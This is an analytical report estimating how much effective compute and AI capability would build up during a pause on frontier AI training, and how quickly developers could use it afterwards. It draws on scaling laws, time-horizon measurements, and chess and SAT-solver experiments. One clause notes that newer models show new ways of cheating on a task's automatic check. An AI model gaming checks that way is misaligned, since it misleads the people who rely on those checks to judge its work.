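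The highest estimates are probably misleading for a pause. MIRI's figure is for "catch-up" progress, which means matching a capability that an earlier model already had. One way to do that with little compute is distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's outputs. During a pause, distillation could produce many smaller copies of the best existing model, but developers would not learn from it how to build a better one.

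### How much of the progress comes from scale

Training runs grew enormously over the period these studies cover, and some of the measured progress may come from that growth. To find the source of the 22,000-fold gain, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without particular innovations (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*). At that scale, the innovations they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

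The largest gain came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with scale: it needed about 1/8 of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance and about 1/29 to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 2023 training budgets and estimate a gain of about 350-fold from the switch. They can account for a 3,360-fold total gain from 2012 to 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. The transformer and a better balance between model size and data, both of which help more at larger scale, account for 88% of that total when it is measured in doublings.

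The remaining changes amount to only about 9% a year. If methods improved that slowly while training runs were capped, a two-year pause would add about a fifth to effective compute. That estimate is probably too low because it leaves out better data, most later stages of training, and the chance of another advance as important as the transformer. The largest models in the scaling experiments also had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Epoch AI points out that the results are extrapolated across five orders of magnitude in compute.

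A rate that researchers measured while training runs were growing fivefold a year may not continue when the runs stop growing.

### Whether a cap on large runs would stop research

Many new methods need little compute to discover. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett tested how many of 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, would have been possible under a cap on compute. For each innovation, he used the original paper to estimate the total number of operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware. Nine of the 36 needed almost no computation, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics.

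Barnett then imagined limiting each project to the compute that trained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or to eight H100 chips. Either of these very strict caps would have ruled out only about half the innovations. The transformer's inventors used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips, less than a ten-millionth of what it took to train Grok 4. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

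However, among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount required is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, a typical innovation of this kind will take about 10²⁴ operations in 2028. A cap at that level might slow research, but it would be 10 to 100 times lower than the compute used to train the leading models of 2025. A pause that stopped only runs larger than today's would still allow nearly all such experiments. It would also leave most research compute in use, since final training runs take only a small part of it.

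Barnett's count covers only published successes, so it misses failed experiments and much of the later work of checking that a method still works in larger models. It also leaves out the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and it counts a small improvement the same as the transformer. On the other hand, researchers under a cap would probably learn to use less compute, which would weaken the cap further.

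Gundlach and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion, that limits on compute may substantially slow progress in methods. The two findings can be reconciled. The transformer, for example, took little compute to invent, but most of its value appeared only in much larger models. Under a cap on large runs, researchers could keep inventing methods without finding out which ones work best at full scale. Some of the benefit would then arrive only after the pause, when developers could test them, so measured progress would be slower during the pause and catch-up growth would be faster afterward.

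If governments could enforce a ban on all capabilities research, however, methods would hardly improve, and most of the build-up would be chips.

### A two-year pause worked through

The table shows how much a developer's effective compute would grow during a two-year pause if its share of the world's compute stayed the same. The three rates of improvement in methods are the rate reconstructed by Gundlach and colleagues, the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, and Epoch AI's best guess.

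| World compute over two years | No new methods | Methods improve 2.1-fold a year | Methods improve 3-fold a year | Methods improve 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth unchanged: 6.3 times | 6.3 times | 28 times | 57 times | 630 times |
| Growth halved: 2.5 times | 2.5 times | 11 times | 23 times | 250 times |
| Growth stopped: no change | none | 4.4 times | 9 times | 100 times |

In the first row, compute keeps doubling every nine months. In the second, it doubles every 18 months, which is roughly what would happen if chip sales stayed flat. In the third, factories only replace chips that wear out. This third case would require much more than a loss of orders from AI researchers.

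In most of the table, better methods add more to the overhang than chips do. Two years of research at the 2024 study's rate, with no growth in compute, would add more than two years of normal chip growth with no research. A pause that allows research to continue could therefore produce a large overhang even if RobertM is right about chips.

For a pause that caps only the largest runs, a buildup of 11 to 57 times seems most likely. Chip growth would probably fall between the first two rows, and methods would probably improve less than Epoch AI's tenfold guess, which covers a period when training runs were growing. If an enforced ban also stopped research, the likely range would be 2.5 to 6.3 times.

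Without a pause, the largest training runs would grow about 25-fold in two years at the current pace, not counting any improvement in methods. A developer with 6.3 times its old compute would start at about a quarter of that level. It could close the gap in raw compute by using a larger share of its chips for one run, but the resulting model might not be as good.

### Where the 32,000-fold estimate goes wrong

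The forum commenter's estimate of a 32,000-fold increase over a three-year pause is most inflated in its assumption of a 64-fold gain from better chips. At Epoch AI's measured rate of 49% a year, performance per dollar rises about 3.3-fold in three years. The assumed eightfold increase in budget is closer, since spending that grows 70% a year rises about fivefold over the same period.

The commenter's assumptions about chips and budgets together give 512 times as much compute, while doubling every nine months for three years gives 16 times. Even the largest training runs, which have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips, would grow only 125-fold in that time.

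The commenter's 64-fold gain from methods is not obviously too high. It amounts to fourfold a year over three years, compared with threefold a year in the 2024 study and tenfold in Epoch AI's best guess. With 16 times the compute, threefold annual progress would give a total gain of about 430-fold, and tenfold would give 16,000-fold. A figure near the commenter's is possible, but only if methods kept improving very quickly for three years while nobody trained a larger model. If chip growth halved, the total at threefold annual progress would be about 108-fold, and if research stopped as well, it would be fourfold.

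## Experiments on what more compute buys with known methods

If a developer came out of a two-year pause with 11 to 57 times its old effective compute, its models' capability would not rise by the same factor. The gain would depend on how well its existing methods respond to more compute. Researchers can test this, though mostly on small models or other kinds of programs.

### Old programs on new computers

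One way to imitate a ban on AI research that allows chipmaking to continue is to run an old program on a modern computer and see how much of the later progress it recovers. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider did this in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020) with SAT solvers, programs that work out whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false.

Fichte and colleagues ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 on a 2019 computer, and three solvers from 2016 to 2019 on a Pentium III from 1999. They also ran each group on a computer of its own generation. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems. The table shows the average share of problems each group solved.

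| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 26% | 40% |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 47% | 95.5% |

Fichte and colleagues call the contest close, with new solvers on the old machine slightly ahead. How much each group gained from the new computer is more relevant to the overhang claim. Twenty years of better hardware added 14 percentage points for the old solvers and 49 for the new ones, so most of the benefit required methods that did not exist in 2003.

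The old solvers also differed greatly in how much the new computer helped them. Siege, from 2003, solved 37 problems on the old computer and 93 on the new one, while Grasp, from 1996, went only from 73 to 76. How much stored hardware helps therefore depends on which methods are in use when a ban begins. Language models have kept improving as training runs have grown, so they probably resemble Siege more than Grasp.

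Programmers had also tuned the newer solvers for newer machines. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 SAT solver competition, solved only 77 problems on the Pentium III, fewer than Siege solved on the 2019 computer. Fichte and colleagues suspect that such tuning contributed to the poor result, and they warn that other problems or solvers might give different results.

### Chess engines

Chess programs allow a finer measurement because the Elo rating system puts players of every strength on one scale. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a chess programmer's experiment from 2019 and 2020, ran 10,000 simulated matches pitting Stockfish 8, then one of the strongest engines, against older engines and slower versions of itself. It imitated older computers by limiting the number of positions Stockfish could examine.

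On a 1994 desktop computer, Stockfish 8 would have matched Garry Kasparov's rating of about 2850. Three years later, IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat him. The newer methods were worth at most 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress. Their advantage shrank on very slow machines, where no program plays well.

That experiment measures the older kind of hardware overhang, in which the computers are ready before the software. A follow-up, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, tests something closer to a pause on research. It compares Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. A good desktop processor from 2021 ran Stockfish about eight times as fast as one from 2013.

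Eight times the compute raised the old Stockfish version's rating by 189 points, enough that it should score about 75% against an opponent at its old level. This closed 50% of the gap to the new version on a rating list that covers many engines, or 30% of the larger gap that Stockfish's developers found by playing versions against each other. Closing the whole gap took about 32 times the compute. An eight-year freeze on Stockfish's methods, with normal progress in desktop processors, would have ended with a jump that recovered roughly a third to a half of the lost progress. The tests covered only fast games of 30 seconds or less.

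These results don't apply directly to language models. A SAT solver or a classical chess engine uses its compute while it runs, which is more like inference than training. The old programs were also already finished and only had to run faster, whereas an AI developer would have to train a new model. The experiments make partial catch-up plausible when methods don't change, but estimating the fraction for language models requires data from language models.

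### Removing improvements one at a time

In an *ablation study*, researchers take a modern model, remove one improvement, and measure how much more compute they need to reach the same performance. If an old method needs compute *C* and a new one needs *C*/5, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of five.

Gundlach and colleagues, who reconstructed progress since 2012 and found that most of it depended on scale, ran such tests on a small transformer. They varied how the model tracks word order, how it keeps its internal values in a stable range, the procedure that adjusts its weights during training, and a few other parts. Most of the changes saved less than half the compute.

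The gains also overlapped. If the individual gains, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, had multiplied fully, the modern model would have needed about 1/22 of the compute, but it needed about 1/8. Multiplying the gains that researchers report during a pause could therefore considerably overestimate an overhang.

The choice of starting point matters even more. Gundlach and colleagues consider increasingly large models that use *mixture of experts*, a design in which only part of the model processes each piece of text. The efficiency of these models improves by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with training compute. But they are always about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so measured progress from that starting point is zero.

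Models trained after a pause should be compared with the best models from before it. Developers would already have transformers, so the advantage of transformers over LSTMs would not be a new gain, although long-run averages of progress in methods include it.

### Gains that grow with scale

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale because the two designs' errors fall at different rates. Suppose that, as compute *C* grows, the part of the error that training can remove falls in proportion to *C*^−p with the old method and *C*^−q with the new one, where *q* is larger than *p*. The compute-equivalent gain is then proportional to

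C^(1 − p/q)

which rises with *C*. If *p* is 0.08 and *q* is 0.10, for example, the gain grows as the fifth root of compute. A method that cut compute threefold in a run of 10²² operations would cut it about 26-fold in a run of Grok 4's size, 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

Methods discovered during a pause could therefore provide larger gains once it ends than anyone had measured. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a discovery that provides a threefold gain today but might provide a 100-fold gain later, when developers apply it with far more compute.

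Other methods might disappoint at full scale. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training data helps small runs but hurts once there is enough compute. Gundlach and colleagues point out the opposite danger, that a method could look worse than the old one in small tests and still be better at full scale. Under a cap on large runs, researchers would not discover either mistake until the restart.

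Estimates differ even for published methods. Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites two other papers in which the gain keeps growing with compute. One estimates a sevenfold gain at 10²² operations, and the other estimates a 20-fold gain at only 10²⁰.

Researchers also disagree about how well small experiments can reveal such methods. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* argues that the most important innovations used by the Chinese company DeepSeek work best at scale. In a reply on the forum LessWrong, a critic said that the three largest advances the essay identifies were first created at tiny scale, and that careful analysis of small experiments might have predicted their value. If the critic is right, researchers could use a pause to develop good methods for training the next large model. Otherwise, they would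 have to do some of that work after the pause ends.

Forethought adds that larger runs make good methods easier to recognise. If nobody had yet invented the transformer, even a badly built one would obviously beat an LSTM with 2026 compute. If so, after a ban on methods research, developers would quickly find some of the missing methods once they could train large models again.

### What a scaling law predicts

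To calculate what more compute buys when methods stay the same, researchers use a *scaling law*, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and its training compute. The best-known one has the form

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here *L* is the model's average error in predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. The error for one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. *N* is the number of parameters in the model, and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on.

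*E* is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because no model can predict text perfectly. *A*/*N*^a is the extra error from limited model size, and *B*/*D*^b is the extra error from limited data. The constants *A* and *B* scale those two errors, and the exponents *a* and *b* set how quickly they shrink as the model and data grow.

Training takes about 6*ND* operations. When a developer splits a larger budget between size and data in the best way, both extra errors fall together, in proportion to

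C^(−ab/(a+b))

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the original constants in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022): *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues showed that these values fitted the reconstructed data poorly. Their fit gives *E* = 1.82, *A* = 482, *B* = 2,085, *a* = 0.348 and *b* = 0.366.

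The table applies both sets of constants to a developer that starts from a training run the size of Grok 4's. Two years of normal chip growth would provide about six times the compute, and three years would provide about 16 times.

| | 2022 constants | 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|
| Total error at the start | 1.775 | 1.864 |
| Total error with 6 times the compute | 1.755 | 1.851 |
| Total error with 16 times the compute | 1.746 | 1.846 |
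| Fall in removable error with 6 times the compute | 24% | 27% |
| Fall in removable error with 16 times the compute | 35% | 39% |

Returns to compute diminish steeply. Each halving of the removable error takes about 91 times as much compute with the 2022 constants, or about 49 times as much with the 2024 constants.

Later experiments suggest returns could be lower still. With Hoffmann's constants, the removable error falls as compute grows, with an exponent of 0.154. Gundlach and colleagues measure an exponent of 0.093 and cite another study with values from 0.092 to 0.106. At 0.093, six times the compute removes only 15% of the removable error, and 16 times removes 23%. The studies used different text and divided it into tokens differently, which affects the exponent, so no single value applies to every developer.

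The table also relies on a large extrapolation, since Grok 4 took nearly 900 times as much compute as Chinchilla, the largest model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained. A developer following the formula would also need far more text and might not find enough.

### Why a small drop in error can matter

A small fall in total error, from 1.775 to 1.746, means that the probability the model typically gives to the correct next token rises from 16.9% to 17.5%.

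But average error over all text is a poor measure of how well a model does difficult work. Much of the error comes from words that nobody could predict, such as which of several names an author chose for a character. The answer to a calculation may be one token among thousands, so a model could get far better at calculation while its average error barely changes.

Small improvements in reliability also add up over a long task. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the task, it has an even chance of completing about 69 steps. Halving its error rate to 0.5% doubles that to about 138 steps.

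If the chance of a mistake fell as fast as the removable error does with the 2022 constants, 16 times the compute would raise the length only from 69 steps to about 106. Real models can do better than this calculation suggests because they can notice and correct their mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the nonprofit evaluator METR's best-known measure of progress, finds that models can complete longer tasks mainly because they are more reliable and adapt better to mistakes.

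### From compute to time horizon

METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. Task length is measured by how long people with relevant expertise take. METR times them on a set of mostly software tasks and has AI models attempt the same tasks.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, looked for a direct link between this measure and training compute. They needed models that were trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute, so they used two freely available families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which each include models of several sizes.

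They had METR-style time-horizon measurements only for the Llama models, and those were less careful than usual. They inferred the other time horizons from scores on standard tests. They also adjusted for differences in the ratio of training data to model size, since Meta trained Llama models of every size on the same text.

Over about four orders of magnitude of compute, the time horizon rose roughly in proportion to

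C^0.454

A single exponent, used for both families and all the tests, accounted for about 95% of the variation within each set of results. With the same methods, six times the compute multiplies the time horizon by about 2.3, and 16 times the compute multiplies it by about 3.5. Doubling the time horizon takes about 4.6 times the compute.

That is much larger than the change in the error. But Whitfill and colleagues found signs of diminishing returns at the top of the range. A curve that allowed the exponent to fall as compute increased fitted slightly better. They call their evidence limited because it comes from only two families.

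After the restart, researchers can also use the additional compute for experiments that lead to better methods. Whitfill and colleagues cite estimates of how research at OpenAI depends on compute and staff. If the number of researchers stays the same, those estimates raise the eventual exponent from 0.454 to about 0.6. Six times the compute would then multiply the time horizon by 2.9 in the long run, and 16 times by 5.2. The extra gain requires new research, so it would not be part of an immediate jump. Their model also excludes a runaway acceleration by AI systems doing research, because it assumes that experimental compute limits progress.

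Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor does not always represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans two to 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 date from 2024, when the best models had time horizons of under an hour. If much of the measured rise fell between two and 30 minutes, the exponent of 0.454 would be too high for today's models.

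Today's models are far beyond that range. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

The doubling time is more reliable than the 27-hour figure. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous analyst, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

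Growth in training compute alone cannot explain the faster pace. The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, which at an exponent of 0.454 would roughly double the time horizon each year, but in late 2026 the time horizon was rising about tenfold a year. Much of the difference must come from better methods and from forms of training and reasoning that did not vary in the comparison of Llama and Qwen models.

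The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR assessed AI research at Anthropic and found that the company had progressed about twice as fast on the index since October 2025 as it had before. METR attributed most of the acceleration in capabilities to AI's contribution to AI research and saw no strong diminishing returns. Because compute, methods and AI assistance all increased together, the index cannot be used to separate their effects.

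### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Scaling laws for next-token error describe pretraining. Developers now follow pretraining with large amounts of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that led to success. This has produced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching from conventional to reasoning models helped about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Normal chip growth would take two and a half years to provide that increase. Reasoning models need much more compute to run, however, so part of the gain comes from moving compute from training to inference.

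Developers then greatly scaled up reinforcement learning, a rough test of how much a sudden increase helps. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen good arguments for expecting very fast progress that year, perhaps a time horizon of eight hours by August. Instead, the time horizon doubled about every 135 days, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 over the longer run. Greenblatt saw no very large jumps, even though several companies had also completed training runs much bigger than GPT-4's.

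A faster trend without a sudden leap is evidence against the most extreme versions of the overhang claim. But companies increased their compute over many months and released models along the way, while a developer with two years of unused chips could try to make the whole increase in one step.

The higher speed has lasted longer than some people expected. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's figures from early 2026, estimated growth at about tenfold a year and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute. Until then, companies could increase the compute used for reinforcement learning faster than their total compute by taking chips from other work. The doubling time Kinniment and colleagues reported in November still amounts to tenfold growth a year.

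Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, with the gains concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on a fourth measure, which tests models on unusual machine learning problems without outside tools, but there was little earlier data for comparison. Compute accumulated during a pause might therefore produce a larger jump in software engineering than in work whose quality is hard to judge.

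Nobody has measured how the gains from reinforcement learning change with scale, as scaling laws do for pretraining. Forethought found no published work relating the compute-equivalent gain from reinforcement learning to the scale of training. Reinforcement learning probably does work better with larger models. A weak model seldom succeeds at a hard task, so training has few successes to reinforce, and several studies found that small models stop improving at a much lower level of performance. If so, a stronger pretrained model after a pause would bring a second gain by making the same reinforcement learning more effective.

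The timing of the gain from longer reasoning depends on what the pause forbids. If companies may still run existing models freely, they can use new chips to let those models reason for longer. Capabilities would then rise during the pause, so the jump when it ends would be smaller. A new round of reinforcement learning would have to wait until the pause ended, but it could then start immediately from an existing model, without a new pretraining run.

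### How large the jump would be

The second premise of the overhang claim is that developers can quickly turn stored inputs into more capable models. The exponent that Whitfill and colleagues estimated allows a rough calculation of how much capability those inputs would add. Their model treats better methods as a multiplier on training compute, so the same exponent applies to effective compute.

The table assumes the build-up that seems most likely for a two-year pause. It converts each gain into months of ordinary progress, using both the seven-month doubling time of 2019 to 2025 and the shorter one of late 2026.

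| Type of two-year pause | Growth in effective compute | Growth in time horizon | Months of progress at the older pace | Months of progress at the late-2026 pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research banned, chip growth halved | 2.5 times | 1.5 times | 4 | 2 |
| Research banned, chip growth unchanged | 6.3 times | 2.3 times | 8 | 4 |
| Large runs capped, low estimate | 11 times | 3.0 times | 11 | 6 |
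| Large runs capped, high estimate | 57 times | 6.3 times | 19 | 10 |

On these figures, developers would recover between 2 and 19 of the 24 months they had lost. At the late-2026 pace, even the highest estimate is less than half of the lost time. Like the chess experiment, these estimates support partial catch-up. They also make full catch-up from stored inputs alone look unlikely.

A partial jump could still be large. A 6.3-fold improvement would raise a model's time horizon from 27 hours to about 170 hours, or a month of full-time work. If that happened over a few months, society would face in one release gains that might otherwise have been spread over several.

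The table's figures could be too low if reinforcement learning responds more strongly to compute than pretraining does, or if methods developed during the pause have much larger effects at full scale. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats the recent speed-up from reinforcement learning as evidence that research effort produces more progress than previously thought. He still considers it plausible that methods would improve much more slowly without larger training runs. If so, a pause that capped those runs would lead to a smaller jump when it ended.

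The table's figures could also be too high. The exponent comes from models much weaker than today's, and it may fall as compute increases. Gains on METR's tasks also may not carry over fully to ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from tests against data from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

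The calculation also assumes that a developer can use all the extra compute well on the first attempt. Gundlach and colleagues tuned their training settings separately for models of different sizes, which takes little compute for small models but an impractical amount for the largest. AI Impacts expects a training run of 10²⁸ operations to go better for a company that completed one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. A company that skipped the intermediate run might therefore gain less from its first large model than the table shows, and reach the full gain only with its second or third.

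## Bottlenecks in data, experiments and time

The estimates for a two-year pause assume that a developer can use all its stored compute effectively. To do that, it also needs enough data, experiments to guide the model's design, and time to do the work in sequence.

### How much text is left

A larger training run needs more text. Under the 2022 scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues, extra compute is best split about evenly between a larger model and more data, so the text needed grows roughly as the square root of compute. At their rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, a run with Grok 4's compute would use about 41 trillion tokens, and one with ten times that compute would use about 129 trillion. Real runs differ, partly because companies often train smaller models on more text, since smaller models are cheaper to run.

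*Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimates that people have publicly posted the equivalent of about 300 trillion usable tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate excludes low-quality text and allows for training on the rest more than once. The tenfold run would fit within the central estimate but not the lowest one.

Training on the same text several times works well up to a point. Muennighoff, Rush, Barak and colleagues (2023) tested this in about 400 training runs for *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. In their fitted formula, a developer with *U* tokens of distinct text who repeats it *R* times after the first pass gets as much benefit as from

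U · [1 + 15.4 · (1 − exp(−R/15.4))]

tokens of new text. Four passes are worth about 3.7 times the original text, almost as much as fresh data. A tenfold run needs only 3.2 times the text, so a developer with enough for its last run could train on the same collection four times. A hundredfold run needs ten times the text, which would take 14 or 15 passes, and no number of passes is worth more than about 16 times the original. The largest models in these experiments had only nine billion parameters, so the formula may not hold for today's.

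After a two-year pause, a developer would have at most about six times its old compute, so a shortage of training text is unlikely to be the main obstacle. After five years of normal chip growth, it would have nearly 100 times as much, and the shortage could become a serious constraint.

### Which data would build up during a pause

Developers can also train on *synthetic data*, which is text written by AI models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained each generation of a model mainly on the previous generation's output, and the models gradually lost the rarer features of the original data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) showed that the damage stayed limited if developers kept the original data and added the synthetic text to it. A company could accumulate synthetic data this way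 during a pause if it could still run its existing models.

It could also prepare tasks for reinforcement learning. Each task consists of a problem and a way to check the answer, and people can write both without a new model. But a model learns most from tasks that it sometimes solves and sometimes fails. Tests on the old model can't show which of the hardest tasks will suit its successor, so some of the prepared tasks may be too easy or too hard.

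Records of what customers ask for would also keep growing, and would grow especially fast if companies had to spend all their compute on inference, as in the pause that Lifland and colleagues describe. Those records would show where existing models fail and what people want from them.

Other data come only from running a newer model. These include its solutions to problems that older models can't solve, people's judgments of its answers, and its characteristic mistakes, such as new ways of cheating on a task's automatic check.

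*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) suggests that such data can be valuable. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, mostly written with the help of its strongest reasoning model. One of the small models learned more from these examples than a similar model did from its own reinforcement learning. The first strong model after a pause could also supply training data for the next ones, but nobody could collect that data before that model existed.

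*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats data as an input to capabilities, and experiments and AI labor as inputs to finding better methods. A shortage of data could therefore hold models back even if methods improved greatly during the pause.

### Why more chips shorten a training run only so far

Much of the work of building a model has to happen in sequence. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) calls this the serial depth of an experiment. More compute lets a company run more experiments side by side, but the company needs a technical advance, such as faster chips, to shorten any one of them.

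Training proceeds in steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of text and the computer adjusts the model's parameters. The next step can't begin until that adjustment is finished. Extra chips allow larger batches, which reduce the number of steps needed, but only up to a point.

McCandlish, Kaplan, Amodei and colleagues (2018) measured this trade-off in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*. If *S* is the number of steps and *E* is the number of examples the model processes, then reaching a given performance requires

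(S/S_min − 1) · (E/E_min − 1) = 1

where *S*_min is the smallest possible number of steps and *E*_min the smallest possible number of examples. Suppose a company starts at the balanced point, with twice the minimum of each. Batches ten times as large, spread over ten times as many chips, would cut the number of steps by 45%. Even unlimited chips could cut it only by half. A larger model can usually make good use of larger batches, so the limit loosens as runs grow, but it doesn't disappear.

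DeepSeek completed the main training of its V3 model in just under two months in 2024, on 2,048 chips. A run with ten times the compute of Grok 4's would take about four to nine months on Colossus 2, depending on how efficiently its chips worked. After a two-year pause, the largest sites might have 2.5 to 6.3 times as much compute, matching growth in the world's total. If the work could spread perfectly over the extra chips, the same run would take two and a half to fifteen weeks.

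### Small runs before large ones

Before a large run, developers train a series of smaller models to choose settings and predict the result. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final error from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much compute. If a pause allowed runs of that size, a company could do much of this preparation before it ended.

Small runs don't reveal every problem. OpenAI wrote in its announcement of GPT-4 that it had trained GPT-3.5 a year earlier to test its new training system. It found and fixed some bugs, and the GPT-4 run was then unusually stable.

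Equipment failures also become more frequent as clusters grow. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model on about 16,000 chips, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster ten times as large would stop about every 19 minutes. Meta still kept the cluster doing useful work more than 90% of the time, but it needed automatic tools to find faults and restart training.

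These cases support Stein-Perlman's point, made for AI Impacts, that a very large training run goes better if the developer has already done one a tenth its size, though he does not know how much better. He describes two extremes for a company that suddenly has far more money for compute. In one, capability depends only on training compute, so the company gets the full benefit immediately. In the other, spending the extra money on a run much larger than any previous one achieves almost nothing. He expects the real effect to fall between the two.

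A company that used up a tenfold overhang in one run would take a step of the same size, scaling up from its last run before the pause. This would be difficult because that run would have taken place at least two years earlier, on older hardware and perhaps with different engineers. Using up a 57-fold overhang at once would also mean skipping an intermediate stage.

### The least time to use up a tenfold overhang

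After the main training run, the company still has to do reinforcement learning and other *post-training*, which turns a raw model into one that can carry out tasks. Some of this work also has to happen in sequence. If a task takes the model an hour and training needs 1,000 successive rounds of attempts, the rounds take about six weeks, although developers can shorten this by overlapping some of them. Testing comes last, and rules such as Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days may lengthen it.

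The table gives two possible schedules for turning a tenfold overhang into a finished model after a two-year pause. The times for the main run come from the calculation for the largest data centers. The longer testing period is the upper end of Amodei's proposal. The other figures are rough assumptions.

| Step | Fast schedule | Slow schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Small and medium test runs | none, all done during the pause | 8 weeks |
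| Main training run | 2.5 weeks | 15 weeks |
| Failures, debugging and restarts | 1 week | 4 weeks |
| Reinforcement learning and other post-training | 4 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Testing before the company uses the model in research | 2 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Total | 9.5 weeks | 50 weeks |

The minimum is therefore about ten weeks, if nearly everything goes well. A company that first did a threefold practice run might need another six weeks. If part of the tenfold gain came from better methods, the main run would need less compute and could be shorter.

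Setbacks are common even without a pause. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) reports that failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A company hurrying through its first large run in two years could easily have similar setbacks.

Whitfill and colleagues' estimated exponent implies that ten times the effective compute would multiply the time horizon by about 2.8, equivalent to five and a half months of progress at the late-2026 pace. If a company gained that much in ten weeks on top of its ordinary progress, it would advance about three and a half times as fast as usual. If the same gain took 50 weeks, it would advance about one and a half times as fast. A jump within months is therefore possible, but developers could hardly use up the overhang in days or weeks. Most of the gain would arrive at once when the new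 model was ready.

### Whether compute can replace researchers

Companies also need experiments to find out which methods work, and experiments require both compute and people to design them. The usefulness of stored compute for research would depend on how well compute and people can substitute for each other.

Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution* (σ), the percentage by which companies increase their use of one input relative to another when the other's relative price rises by 1%. If σ is above one, the inputs are *substitutes*, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below one, they are *complements*, and the scarcer input limits output. At zero, extra units of one are useless without more of the other.

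A common formula for the speed of research, with compute *K*, labor *L* and equal weight on both, is

speed = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The table shows what this formula predicts when a company resumes research with 6.3 times its old compute and the same amount of labor.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research speed with 6.3 times the compute | Highest speed with unlimited compute |
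|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 3.2 times | no limit |
| 1 | 2.5 times | no limit |
| 0.83 | 2.3 times | 32 times |
| 0.71 | 2.1 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.5 | 1.7 times | 2 times |
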